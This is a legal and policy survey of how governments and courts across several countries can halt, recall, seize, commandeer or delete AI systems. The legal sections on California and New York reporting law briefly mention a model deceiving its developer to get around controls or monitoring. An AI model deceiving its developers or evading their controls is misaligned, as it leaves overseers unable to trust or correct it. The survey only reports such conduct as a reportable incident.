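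As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have recalled or withdrawn any model. It may lack the staff to do so quickly, since its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission also cannot use the Act against systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, because the Act does not cover them.

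### China, Korea and Vietnam

China's rules on "human-like interactive" services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. A company that discovers a major security threat in its service must limit the service's functions or stop it, and keep the relevant records. Regulators can require a company that breaks the rules to suspend new registrations or related services. They can order it to stop providing the service if it refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious.

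The fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, so for a large company the order to stop is a far more serious penalty. App stores must also refuse to list an offending app, suspend its services or remove it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already let regulators suspend a service in similar circumstances. They also allow "technical and other necessary measures" against services from outside the mainland, presumably including blocking. China can therefore cut residents off from a foreign model without the developer's cooperation, though the model keeps running elsewhere.

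Korea has the most direct emergency power of the three countries. Under Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. A developer, user or service provider that receives the request must comply unless it has good cause not to. A hospital could presumably argue that switching a system off would endanger more patients than leaving it on.

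However, the Korean government can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function. An agency could therefore make a valid request to a company that could not carry it out quickly. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no dedicated organisation supports it.

Korea's newer AI Framework Act, in force since 22 January 2026, did little to fix this. It mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it. The science and technology minister can order a company to "cease or correct" a violation, but only after an investigation. Perez counts this as a power to halt a system because a company without the required safety measures might have to withdraw its system until it had them.

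Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, temporarily suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. Operators must record and report the incident and help with the repair. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

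Vietnam's AI law gives systems that were running before it took effect until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the state authority can have a system suspended or shut down if it determines that the system risks causing serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. The EU, by contrast, largely exempts older high-risk systems from its AI Act.

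### Orders to developers, operators and hosts

| Power | Who can use it | Who must carry it out | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Provider, operator, importer or distributor | A risky system that breaks the Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Provider of the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |
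| China, 2026 rules, Article 30 | Cybersecurity and other departments | Service provider | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances |
| Korea, 2020 act, Article 60 | Head of any central agency | Developer, user or service provider | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Competent state agency | Not stated, but presumably developer or provider | Serious incident |
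| Vietnam, Article 35 | State AI authority | Not stated; covers systems already running in March 2026 | Risk of serious harm |

None of these provisions names cloud hosts, but a host may still receive an order if it also has another role. For example, AWS might count as a distributor under the EU AI Act when it sells another company's AI system, and a Korean agency might treat a cloud company as a service provider. If a company only rents out servers, these laws give the regulator no clear way to order the company to switch them off.

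This matters most when the developer does not run the model. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to recall Claude, Anthropic would need AWS's help to withdraw it from Bedrock, and every customer there would lose the model. An order to the hospital group to cut off its own agent would be easier to carry out and would affect far fewer people.

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, the general law on market surveillance, also lets EU authorities require internet companies to restrict access to a website or app that offers a product, as a last resort against a serious risk. Such an order would keep people in the EU from reaching a chatbot through its website, but it would not stop the model from running, and it would probably do little about an agent that connects to the model directly.

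### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models, but neither lets an official halt a model. Both require developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

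In California, the developer has 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require a report to an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty.

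Perez points out that neither law specifies what the recipient of a report should do with it or ensures that the recipient has the expertise to respond. An official who learned that a model was evading its developer's controls could ask the developer to stop it, or look for the power to order a halt in another law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it has not become law. A report could still make a halt more likely, because a developer that has described its model as dangerous would find it harder to justify keeping it running.

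### California's orders to self-driving fleets

California officials have a more immediate power over driverless cars, which Perez's survey omits because it excludes vehicle codes. Under Assembly Bill 1777, enacted in 2024, emergency officials can send a driverless car company an "emergency geofencing message" that marks an area, such as the streets around a fire. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The requirement took effect on 1 July 2026.

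Under the order, the cars leave but their software keeps running. This is usually safer than stopping them in place, because a stopped car could block a fire engine. It is also practical, because the company that receives the order already uses a remote connection to send its cars to passengers. A car that has lost its connection or is stuck in traffic may take longer to leave.

In Texas, if an automated vehicle is not in safe operational condition, the responsible state department must suspend, revoke or cancel its authorisation, or restrict how it operates.

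## Emergency powers to halt or commandeer an AI system

Governments also have emergency and wartime statutes that do not mention AI. Legislatures wrote most of them with factories, fuel or telephone lines in mind, but the wording is often broad enough to cover a model or a data centre. Some go further than the AI laws by letting a government take property or make a company work for it.

No government appears to have used any power in the table to halt, seize or repurpose a running AI system. The US order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 most likely relied on export-control law instead, according to legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

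| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it could do to an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I (US) | A need of national defence | President, or an agency acting for the president | Repurpose it, or give its capacity to other users |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US) | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | President | Halt dealings that involve foreign parties; seize only in hostilities |
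| Communications Act, section 706(d) (US) | Proclaimed war or threat of war | President | Close or take over network facilities |
| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 (UK) | Serious emergency that existing law cannot handle in time | Ministers, through the monarch | Halt, seize or repurpose it |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law (China) | Threat to sovereignty, unity, territory or security | Standing Committee of the national legislature | Halt, seize or repurpose it |
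| Goods Availability Act (Netherlands) | Risk to the supply of essential goods | Economic affairs minister | Control a company's decisions about goods |

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from the Korean War. Its section of the U.S. Code titled *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president require any company capable of filling a defence order to accept it and fill it before other orders. The president may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he or she considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. Neither power requires a declared emergency.

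*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that federal agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software and IT services. A priority order under the Act would require an AI company to fill the Pentagon's requests before those of other customers. If the cloud host was short of chips, those customers would have to wait, so a hospital's agent could become slow or unavailable even though nobody had ordered a halt. The hospital probably could not recover damages, because the Act protects companies from liability for complying with an order. A company that wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both.

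Presidents have used the allocation power much less. The government used it during the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and two administrations used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to redirect medical supplies. The DPA lets the president use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship to civilians. Advanced chips might meet that test. Model weights would be a harder case, because they can be copied for the Pentagon without reducing anyone else's supply.

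The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government seize property. Its original requisition power lapsed in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

The remaining powers are also temporary. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that President Trump signed a stopgap funding law in September 2026 that runs to 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the same date for the DPA's expiry. The law firm Haynes Boone says that if Congress does not renew the DPA by then, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, though they can arguably still place orders under existing ones. The DPA lapsed in this way for several weeks in late 2025.

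A bill in the House would extend the Defense Production Act (DPA) to 2031 but confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president would have to declare an emergency before using Title I to compel an AI developer, though presidents often declare emergencies.

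### Could an order remove a model's restrictions?

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, which refused to allow Claude to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped the threat within days, so no court ruled on it. By then, legal scholars had analyzed two different orders the government might have issued.

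The milder order would require Anthropic to supply the same model without its contractual restrictions. The government could argue that only the terms of sale would change, since the weights would be identical. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of its product and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither argument is a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein finds that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

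The detailed rules support arguments on both sides. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. It cannot reject an allocation order on that ground, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* (2014) requires it to comply as far as it can. But the same rule forbids the company to impose terms that differ from those it had before the order. Anthropic could argue that this allows it to keep an existing usage policy. The government would reply that the statute lets the president set the conditions, and that a statute prevails over a regulation.

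Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, objected in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no government had ever used the DPA to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe. The lack of precedent does not make such an order unlawful, but under the "major questions" doctrine, courts are suspicious when the executive finds a vast new power in an old, ambiguous statute.

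The milder order would have changed very little technically at the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce the usage policy through software. The milder order would have made forbidden uses lawful under the contract, but the Pentagon could already attempt them. Claude might still have refused some requests.

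The harsher order would make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove those refusals. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe that the DPA can force companies to make things they do not ordinarily sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The government's best textual argument is that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

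Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request because Congress had not granted that authority. The government would have a better case under the DPA, which expressly allows compulsion, than under the general procedural statute it used against Apple.

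Forced retraining also raises a free-speech objection. If decisions about how a model should respond are editorial choices, an order to change them could compel a company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. Scholars disagree about whether it covers model training. The government would probably have a stronger case for a model on a classified network than for a public chatbot, because it could argue that the classified model communicates nothing to the public on Anthropic's behalf.

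Retraining also needs skilled staff, and the DPA's power to compel contracts excludes contracts of employment. The government could order Anthropic to retrain the model but could not use this power to stop its engineers from resigning. It might instead demand the weights and give the job to another contractor, if a court accepted that weights were "materials" the government could allocate.

A developer that received either order would probably comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. Baker points out that the threat alone may change a company's behaviour. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the DPA on AI, but only to make developers report on matters such as training and safety tests. President Trump repealed it in 2025.

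### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most US sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and prohibit transactions involving it. These orders bind people and companies under US jurisdiction.

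The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is well suited to halting a foreign operator's use of an American service. If the president blocked a foreign company's property, US cloud hosts and developers would have to stop serving that company. The act does not fit a dispute between an American developer and an American operator over servers in Virginia, unless a foreign party has an interest in the system.

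Blocking freezes property but does not transfer ownership, and courts have generally refused to treat it as a taking that requires compensation. The president may confiscate property only when the US is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals, and only from foreign parties involved. Even then, IEEPA gives the president no power to make a developer retrain its model.

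IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", such as publications and films. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on these exemptions when they stopped Trump from banning the video app TikTok. A developer whose model mainly produces text could try the same argument, though no court appears to have decided whether a model's output qualifies. The Supreme Court also read IEEPA narrowly in early 2026, holding that the act did not authorise Trump's emergency tariffs.

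An order against a foreign model might work like the 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The Commerce Department used rules based on IEEPA to bar Kaspersky from selling its software in the US and from supplying updates, but customers who already had the software could keep using it. A similar ban could remove a Chinese open-weight model from American cloud platforms, but not from companies' own machines. The US has used IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, but apparently never to switch off a model.

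### Wartime powers over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president several powers over communications, which apply under different conditions. In a national emergency, the president can close radio stations or hand them to a government department. The Justice Department (1941) concluded in an opinion that the president could take over and control radio stations under the circumstances at the time. The president can close wire communications facilities, remove their equipment or let a government department use them only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the US.

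The statute does not define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would restrain a president, according to JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025). It does require "just compensation" for government use or control (U.S. Code, 2010). The president sets the amount, and an owner who considers it too low receives 75 per cent and can sue for the rest.

Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* interprets the emergency power over wire communications as covering telephone and internet networks. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary by Rep. Eshoo's office of a bill to limit these powers, notes that nobody can simply shut down a decentralised internet. An order against a few large carriers could still cut off many users.

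It is less clear whether a data centre is a facility for "wire communication". Its cables and routers fit that description well. The servers that run a model compute rather than transmit, although the statutory definition also covers equipment "incidental" to transmission. Matthew Conaty, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, has warned about a separate wartime power that lets the president give some communications priority over others. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, he is concerned that a president could use it to slow the data centres behind hostile platforms.

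If a carrier cut a data centre's outside connections, remote operators would lose the model but the model would keep running inside.

### Limits on US emergency powers

In April 1952, President Truman, without relying on a statute, ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers, under government instructions. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no power to do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress, and Congress had rejected a proposal for such seizures five years earlier.

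A president who seized a developer's weights by decree alone would face the same objection. The *Youngstown* opinion mentioned two statutes under which Truman might have seized property if he had met their conditions. Of the two, the DPA's requisition power has lapsed, but section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is still in force. It lets the president place compulsory orders with companies for "articles or materials" the armed forces are to receive, and take over the facilities of a company that refuses to fill them, in return for fair compensation. A court would have to decide whether a language model counts as an article or a material.

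The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, even temporarily. In 1951, the Supreme Court made the government bear the operating losses of a coal mine that it had controlled for about five months to prevent a strike. But in 1958, the Court refused compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had ordered to close during the Second World War to free workers and equipment for other uses. A developer would therefore have a much better claim to compensation if the government took over its servers than if it ordered the developer to turn them off.

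Taking a copy of the weights could also require compensation, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The amount would be hard to calculate if the developer kept its own copy. The developer would usually have to sue afterward in the Court of Federal Claims, and by then the government might have been using the model for years.

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process also normally requires the government to give someone notice and a chance to respond before depriving them of property or liberty. Officials can postpone these steps in a real emergency. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had denied Anthropic due process when it blacklisted the company, and had shown no urgency that would justify the denial. A government that had negotiated with a developer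 for months would have difficulty claiming an emergency.

### The United Kingdom

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 contains the UK's broadest emergency power. It covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, as well as war and terrorism that threaten serious damage to national security. The monarch can make temporary regulations on ministers' advice if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. A senior minister can make them directly if going through the monarch would cause serious delay.

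Emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 can bind anyone in the part of the UK to which they apply. They can ban an activity and allow officials to requisition, confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation". The government could therefore order a British data centre to stop running a model, take its servers or use them for hospitals. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike them down if they are disproportionate or breach human rights. The government did not use Part 2 even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

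The National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies when someone gains control of a company or an asset, and AI is one of its sensitive sectors. A minister can block or reverse the deal, or appoint someone to run or supervise the business. Compensation is discretionary, and the companies can seek judicial review. If a foreign buyer acquired a British AI developer, the minister could stop it from moving the weights abroad. The minister could not use this law in a dispute between a developer and an operator if no one had gained control of either company or of an asset.

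The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, contains a more specific power over data centres. In its original form, it would regulate most data centres of at least one megawatt. If a compromised system, or the threat of one, endangered national security, the secretary of state could direct the company running the data centre to take necessary and proportionate action. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The government might use such a direction to make a cloud host disconnect a hijacked AI agent. The power would be a poor basis for taking over the servers, because its purpose is to secure them.

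### China

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has let the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area to protect national security or public order, or to deal with a major public-security incident. The State Council, the country's cabinet, must decide on or approve the restriction. The authorities had already done something similar in Xinjiang, where they cut off most internet access for about ten months after riots in 2009. An order under the law would cut off only remote access to a model.

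Under China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the state can control industries such as telecommunications and information networks once the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on mobilisation. It can then also requisition facilities and equipment from companies and individuals, who must comply. It must return what it can after use and compensate owners for direct economic losses. The requisition power could cover a data centre and its chips, though the law does not mention model weights.

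For smaller emergencies, such as natural disasters and industrial accidents, the Emergency Response Law lets governments, including local ones, requisition equipment and premises in return for compensation. Owners can contest some official decisions in court, but Chinese courts do not accept administrative suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.

Foreign ownership would offer little protection against an emergency order. Two Chinese companies, Sinnet and NWCD, operate AWS's regions in mainland China under local licensing rules. A Chinese official could order those companies' staff to disconnect a model or hand over a machine without contacting Amazon.

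### Nexperia

In 2025, the Dutch government took control of decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia without taking its property. Nexperia, which has its head office in the Netherlands and is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The UK had already used the National Security and Investment Act in 2022 to force Nexperia to sell most of a chip factory in Wales.

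On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952 against Nexperia. The government said it feared Europe would lose important technology and production capacity. For up to a year, the minister could block or reverse company decisions that threatened them, such as moving assets abroad, while ordinary production continued. In a separate case brought by some of Nexperia's own executives, an Amsterdam court suspended its Chinese chief executive and placed almost all of its shares under an independent administrator.

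These measures gave the Dutch authorities and the new managers control over the head office, but Nexperia sent most of the chips it made in Europe to China for packaging. On 4 October, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The Chinese subsidiary then told its staff they could disregard instructions from the Netherlands, and the head office stopped sending it wafers. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda cut production.

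China began to allow some exports again in November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The court's measures remained in place, so Wingtech did not immediately regain control.

Karremans had used a valid Dutch law, but it gave him no practical control over the factory in China. An AI developer's home government could have the same problem. It could forbid the directors to transfer model weights abroad, but a foreign subsidiary that already had the weights and enough servers could ignore the head office and keep the model running. The subsidiary's host government could also retaliate against other companies, as China did by restricting supplies to carmakers that had no part in the dispute.

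### Data centres in armed conflict

In war, an enemy state can halt an AI system by destroying the data centre that runs it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes the attack as probably the first direct military attack on a large US cloud company.

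Cloud customers usually protect themselves by spreading work across several "availability zones", groups of data centres that should not fail together. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region at once. Customers lost access to banking and delivery apps. Further attacks damaged AWS sites in Bahrain in March and April, and Amazon expected full repairs to take months, according to the digital-rights group SMEX. US and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran.

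The law of armed conflict protects civilian objects but allows attacks on military objectives. A data centre becomes a military objective if its use or intended use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to AI. A data centre that runs a model for military planning would qualify, but one that trained the model before the war and no longer has any military use would not. A cloud host's contract with an army is not enough, because the particular building must serve the army or be intended to.

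Iranian state television claimed that the attacks were meant to identify the data centres' role in supporting enemy forces. An attacker has to establish that role before it strikes. Just Security found no public evidence that any army was using these buildings, and noted that US rules generally keep military data on American territory or military bases. If the data centres had no current or planned military use, the strikes were unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) also concludes that the public record does not show that the strikes were lawful.

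Many data centres serve both armies and civilians, and under the prevailing view, this military use makes the whole building a lawful target. The US and Israel do not count damage to the civilian servers inside when they judge whether an attack is proportionate. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, and its approach would also require an attacker to consider less destructive methods, such as a cyber operation that disables only the military's access. Both approaches count foreseeable physical harm elsewhere, such as deaths in a hospital that has lost its systems. An attacker may not know that the hospital depends on the data centre, since cloud hosts rarely reveal which customers use which building.

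Armies that use commercial clouds must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians, for example by keeping military AI off servers that hold health records. The legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that mixing the two could itself raise legal concerns if it made an attack more likely.

The cloud host may find it hard to recover its losses. The investment treaty between the US and Bahrain requires Bahrain to treat American investors no worse than its own or other foreign investors in any measures it takes over war losses (Leeds Beckett University, 2026). It does not require Bahrain to pay for damage by Iran. A host government may also requisition a data centre for emergency use during a war. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) notes that a foreign owner might bring a treaty claim against the government, but that national-security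 exceptions may limit what the owner recovers.

An invading army could also capture a data centre intact. The Hague Regulations of 1907 generally forbid an occupying army to confiscate private property, but allow it to seize privately owned equipment for transmitting news. It must return the equipment and settle compensation when peace is made. Lawyers could dispute whether this wording covers AI servers. To run the models stored there, the army would also need technicians, electricity and the keys to the encrypted disks. Without the keys, it could still erase the machines and load an open-weight model.

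## Seizure and custody ordered by courts

In peacetime, investigators usually need a judge's permission to seize someone's server, and companies usually need it to recover their stolen files. US courts can issue several kinds of order, some of which take effect before the owner knows that anyone has applied for one.

| Order | What the applicant must show | Whom the judge hears first | What happens to the system |
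|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Probable cause to believe that a particular place holds evidence, proceeds or tools of a crime | Investigators only | Police take the machines or copy their contents |
| Criminal forfeiture | A conviction, and a link between the property and the offence | The defendant; other owners usually have to wait until afterwards | The government becomes the owner |
| Civil forfeiture | That the property was more likely than not involved in a crime | Often investigators only at the seizure, then the owner before judgment | The government becomes the owner |
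| Civil seizure of a trade secret | Probable theft, and a target who would hide or destroy the secret | The applicant only | The court holds it |
| Injunction | Likely success, likely irreparable harm, and a favourable balance of hardship and public interest | Both sides, except in an emergency | The holder keeps it but must obey |
| Preservation order | That evidence might otherwise disappear | Usually both sides | The holder keeps it and may not delete it |

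### Warrants and forfeiture

Suppose an engineer quits an American developer, takes a copy of its model weights, and runs them at a start-up on servers rented in Virginia. To search the servers, an FBI agent would swear a statement explaining why the machines probably hold evidence of the theft. A magistrate judge would read it without hearing from the start-up or the cloud host, and could then sign a warrant describing the place to search and the items to take. Agents would normally have 14 days to carry it out. They could remove the machines, which would halt everything on them, or copy the disks and leave the system running. Anyone whose property was taken could then ask the court to return it.

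A warrant lets the government take possession of property, but the government needs a forfeiture judgment to own it. Prosecutors can seek that judgment in a criminal case, where they must first convict the defendant, or in a civil case against the property itself, which requires no conviction.

The cloud host could keep its servers by proving that it did not know about the crime, or that it did what it reasonably could to stop the crime once it found out. Congress made this defence generally available in 2000. Owners had less protection in 1974, when the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico keep a leased yacht on which police had found marijuana, although the leasing company knew nothing about the drugs and had no warning of the seizure. The Court accepted the lack of warning partly because a yacht can be moved before a hearing. That reason applies more strongly to model weights, which can be moved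 much faster.

### Civil seizures and injunctions

The developer in this example can go to court without waiting for the police. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets it ask a federal judge to send officers to seize the stolen weights without warning the start-up. The judge may agree only in extraordinary circumstances. The developer must show that it would probably win, that the start-up actually has the weights, and that the start-up would evade an ordinary injunction. It must also show that refusing the seizure would harm it substantially more than granting the seizure would harm third parties, which might protect a hospital whose agent ran on the same machine.

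The court keeps whatever the officers take and must hold a hearing within seven days. Until then, nobody may connect a seized storage device to a network unless both sides agree, so neither can use that copy to run an online service. If the seizure was wrongful, the start-up can claim damages from the developer.

An injunction would leave the weights where they are and order the start-up to stop using them. The applicant must show that irreparable harm is likely. Perez notes that the Supreme Court considers a standard of mere possibility "too lenient". In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Injunctions also bind people who knowingly help a defendant disobey, so a cloud host that had read the order would take a risk by continuing to run the model.

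Courts can also use injunctions to keep access open. Perez describes how hiQ, a data company that automatically collected information from LinkedIn, obtained an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it. An appeals court upheld the order twice. In 2022, more than five years after the dispute began, the trial court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on automated collection, and hiQ accepted a permanent injunction against itself. An operator that lost access to a model could ask for a similar temporary order, though the supplier would cite its contractual right to suspend access.

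An injunction against a government may protect a company only briefly. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked a six-month federal ban on deepwater drilling. The Interior Department withdrew the ban and issued a new one with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt of court, because the injunction covered only the first ban. A developer that persuaded a court to lift an order halting its model could face a new order within days.

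### Megaupload

In January 2012, US authorities shut down Megaupload, a file-storage site whose owners they had charged with large-scale copyright infringement. Megaupload rented many of its servers from Carpathia Hosting, a company in Virginia that prosecutors had not charged. Carpathia Hosting's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* put the total at 1,103 servers holding 25 petabytes of data. Storing them cost $9,000 a day, according to Silicon UK's *Prosecution Asks Megaupload Users To Buy Back Their Data*. Megaupload could not pay because the government had seized its assets.

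After examining the servers, investigators told Carpathia it could delete the contents, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. But the servers held the files of many people not accused of a crime, and the defendants wanted evidence for their trial. Carpathia asked the court to make the government or the defendants take the servers or pay for storing them. It also proposed a procedure for customers to retrieve their files before it deleted anything. The U.S. government (2012) replied that the storage bill was not a matter of criminal evidence for the court to settle, and that Carpathia was losing no revenue by keeping the servers in otherwise vacant space.

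One of the customers was Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high-school sports in Ohio and sold the footage. Goodwin told the court that his own hard drive had failed shortly after the seizure, so the copies at Carpathia were all he had. He asked for them in May 2012 under the rule that lets people reclaim property after a search. The U.S. government answered that it did not have his files and did not object to his retrieving them. It said he could hire a forensic expert and reimburse Carpathia. According to Courthouse News, prosecutors estimated that copying all the servers would take 22,000 hours. They refused to pay for retrieving his files.

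The court ruled in October 2012 that it could not decide without an evidentiary hearing, according to a filing by Megaupload (2012). Four years later, TorrentFreak (2016) reported that Goodwin was still asking for a decision.

The government had shut down Megaupload without taking most of the hardware or accepting any duty towards Megaupload's users. An operator whose AI agent ran on the same servers could have lost its logs, its instructions and any fine-tuned model stored there, even though nobody else claimed to own them. It could sue the host or Megaupload, which rented the servers, but the host had not been paid and Megaupload could not access its money. A separate copy of his files would have helped Goodwin more than any of the legal arguments.

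### Action on running machines

Courts have also let investigators and companies interfere with machines without taking them from their owners. Most of these cases involve botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. In 2010, Microsoft persuaded a Virginia judge to have more than 270 web addresses disconnected from the Waledac botnet without warning the people who controlled it. The order went to the company that ran the .com registry, so Microsoft did not have to find the criminals or touch the infected computers.

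The Justice Department went further against the Coreflood botnet in 2011. With a Connecticut court's permission, it replaced the criminals' control servers with its own, which sent infected computers a command to stop running the malware. The malware stayed on the computers and started again whenever they restarted, so the servers had to keep sending the command. Perez observes that even when a judge acts quickly, investigators still need time to detect such a threat and work out where to interrupt it.

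In April 2021, a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to delete web shells from hundreds of private servers in the US. Hackers had broken into many organisations' Microsoft Exchange email servers and left these small programs so they could return, and some owners had not removed them. The FBI connected through each web shell, copied it as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it. The FBI did not have to tell the owners first, although they were victims of the crime, because the warrant allowed it to delay notice for up to 30 days.

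The FBI relied on a 2016 change to the rules on warrants, which lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Investigators could try to use the same rule against an AI agent that hackers had installed on other people's servers, but the technical conditions would be harder to meet. In 2021, the FBI knew exactly which file to delete and could reach it through the hackers' own program. The FBI did not repair the weakness that had let the hackers in or search for other malware. The email servers did not need the deleted file, but if hackers took over a hospital's existing agent, deleting the agent could interrupt legitimate bookings.

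### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has required companies to destroy models without taking custody of them. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had trained a face-recognition model on users' photographs without proper consent. In 2021 the FTC gave the company 90 days to delete the face data and any models or algorithms developed with it. Perez points out that if the FTC had ordered Everalbum to delete only the photographs, the company would have kept the model it had collected them for.

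The FTC obtained a similar order in 2024 against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in its shops. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them, and could not use facial recognition in its shops for five years. It also had to tell outside companies that held the images or models to delete them.

Both companies settled. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law to bring a complaint, and if the company settles, the FTC does not have to prove its case at trial. The company can negotiate the terms, usually without the involvement of people who depend on the model.

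The FTC also largely has to trust the company. Everalbum and Rite Aid each had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Perez argues that outsiders would find deletion hard to check because a company can quickly copy a model's weights, and further training can make a derivative difficult to recognise. If the model ran on rented servers, an inspector would also need to search the cloud host's backups.

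### Copyright and the model itself

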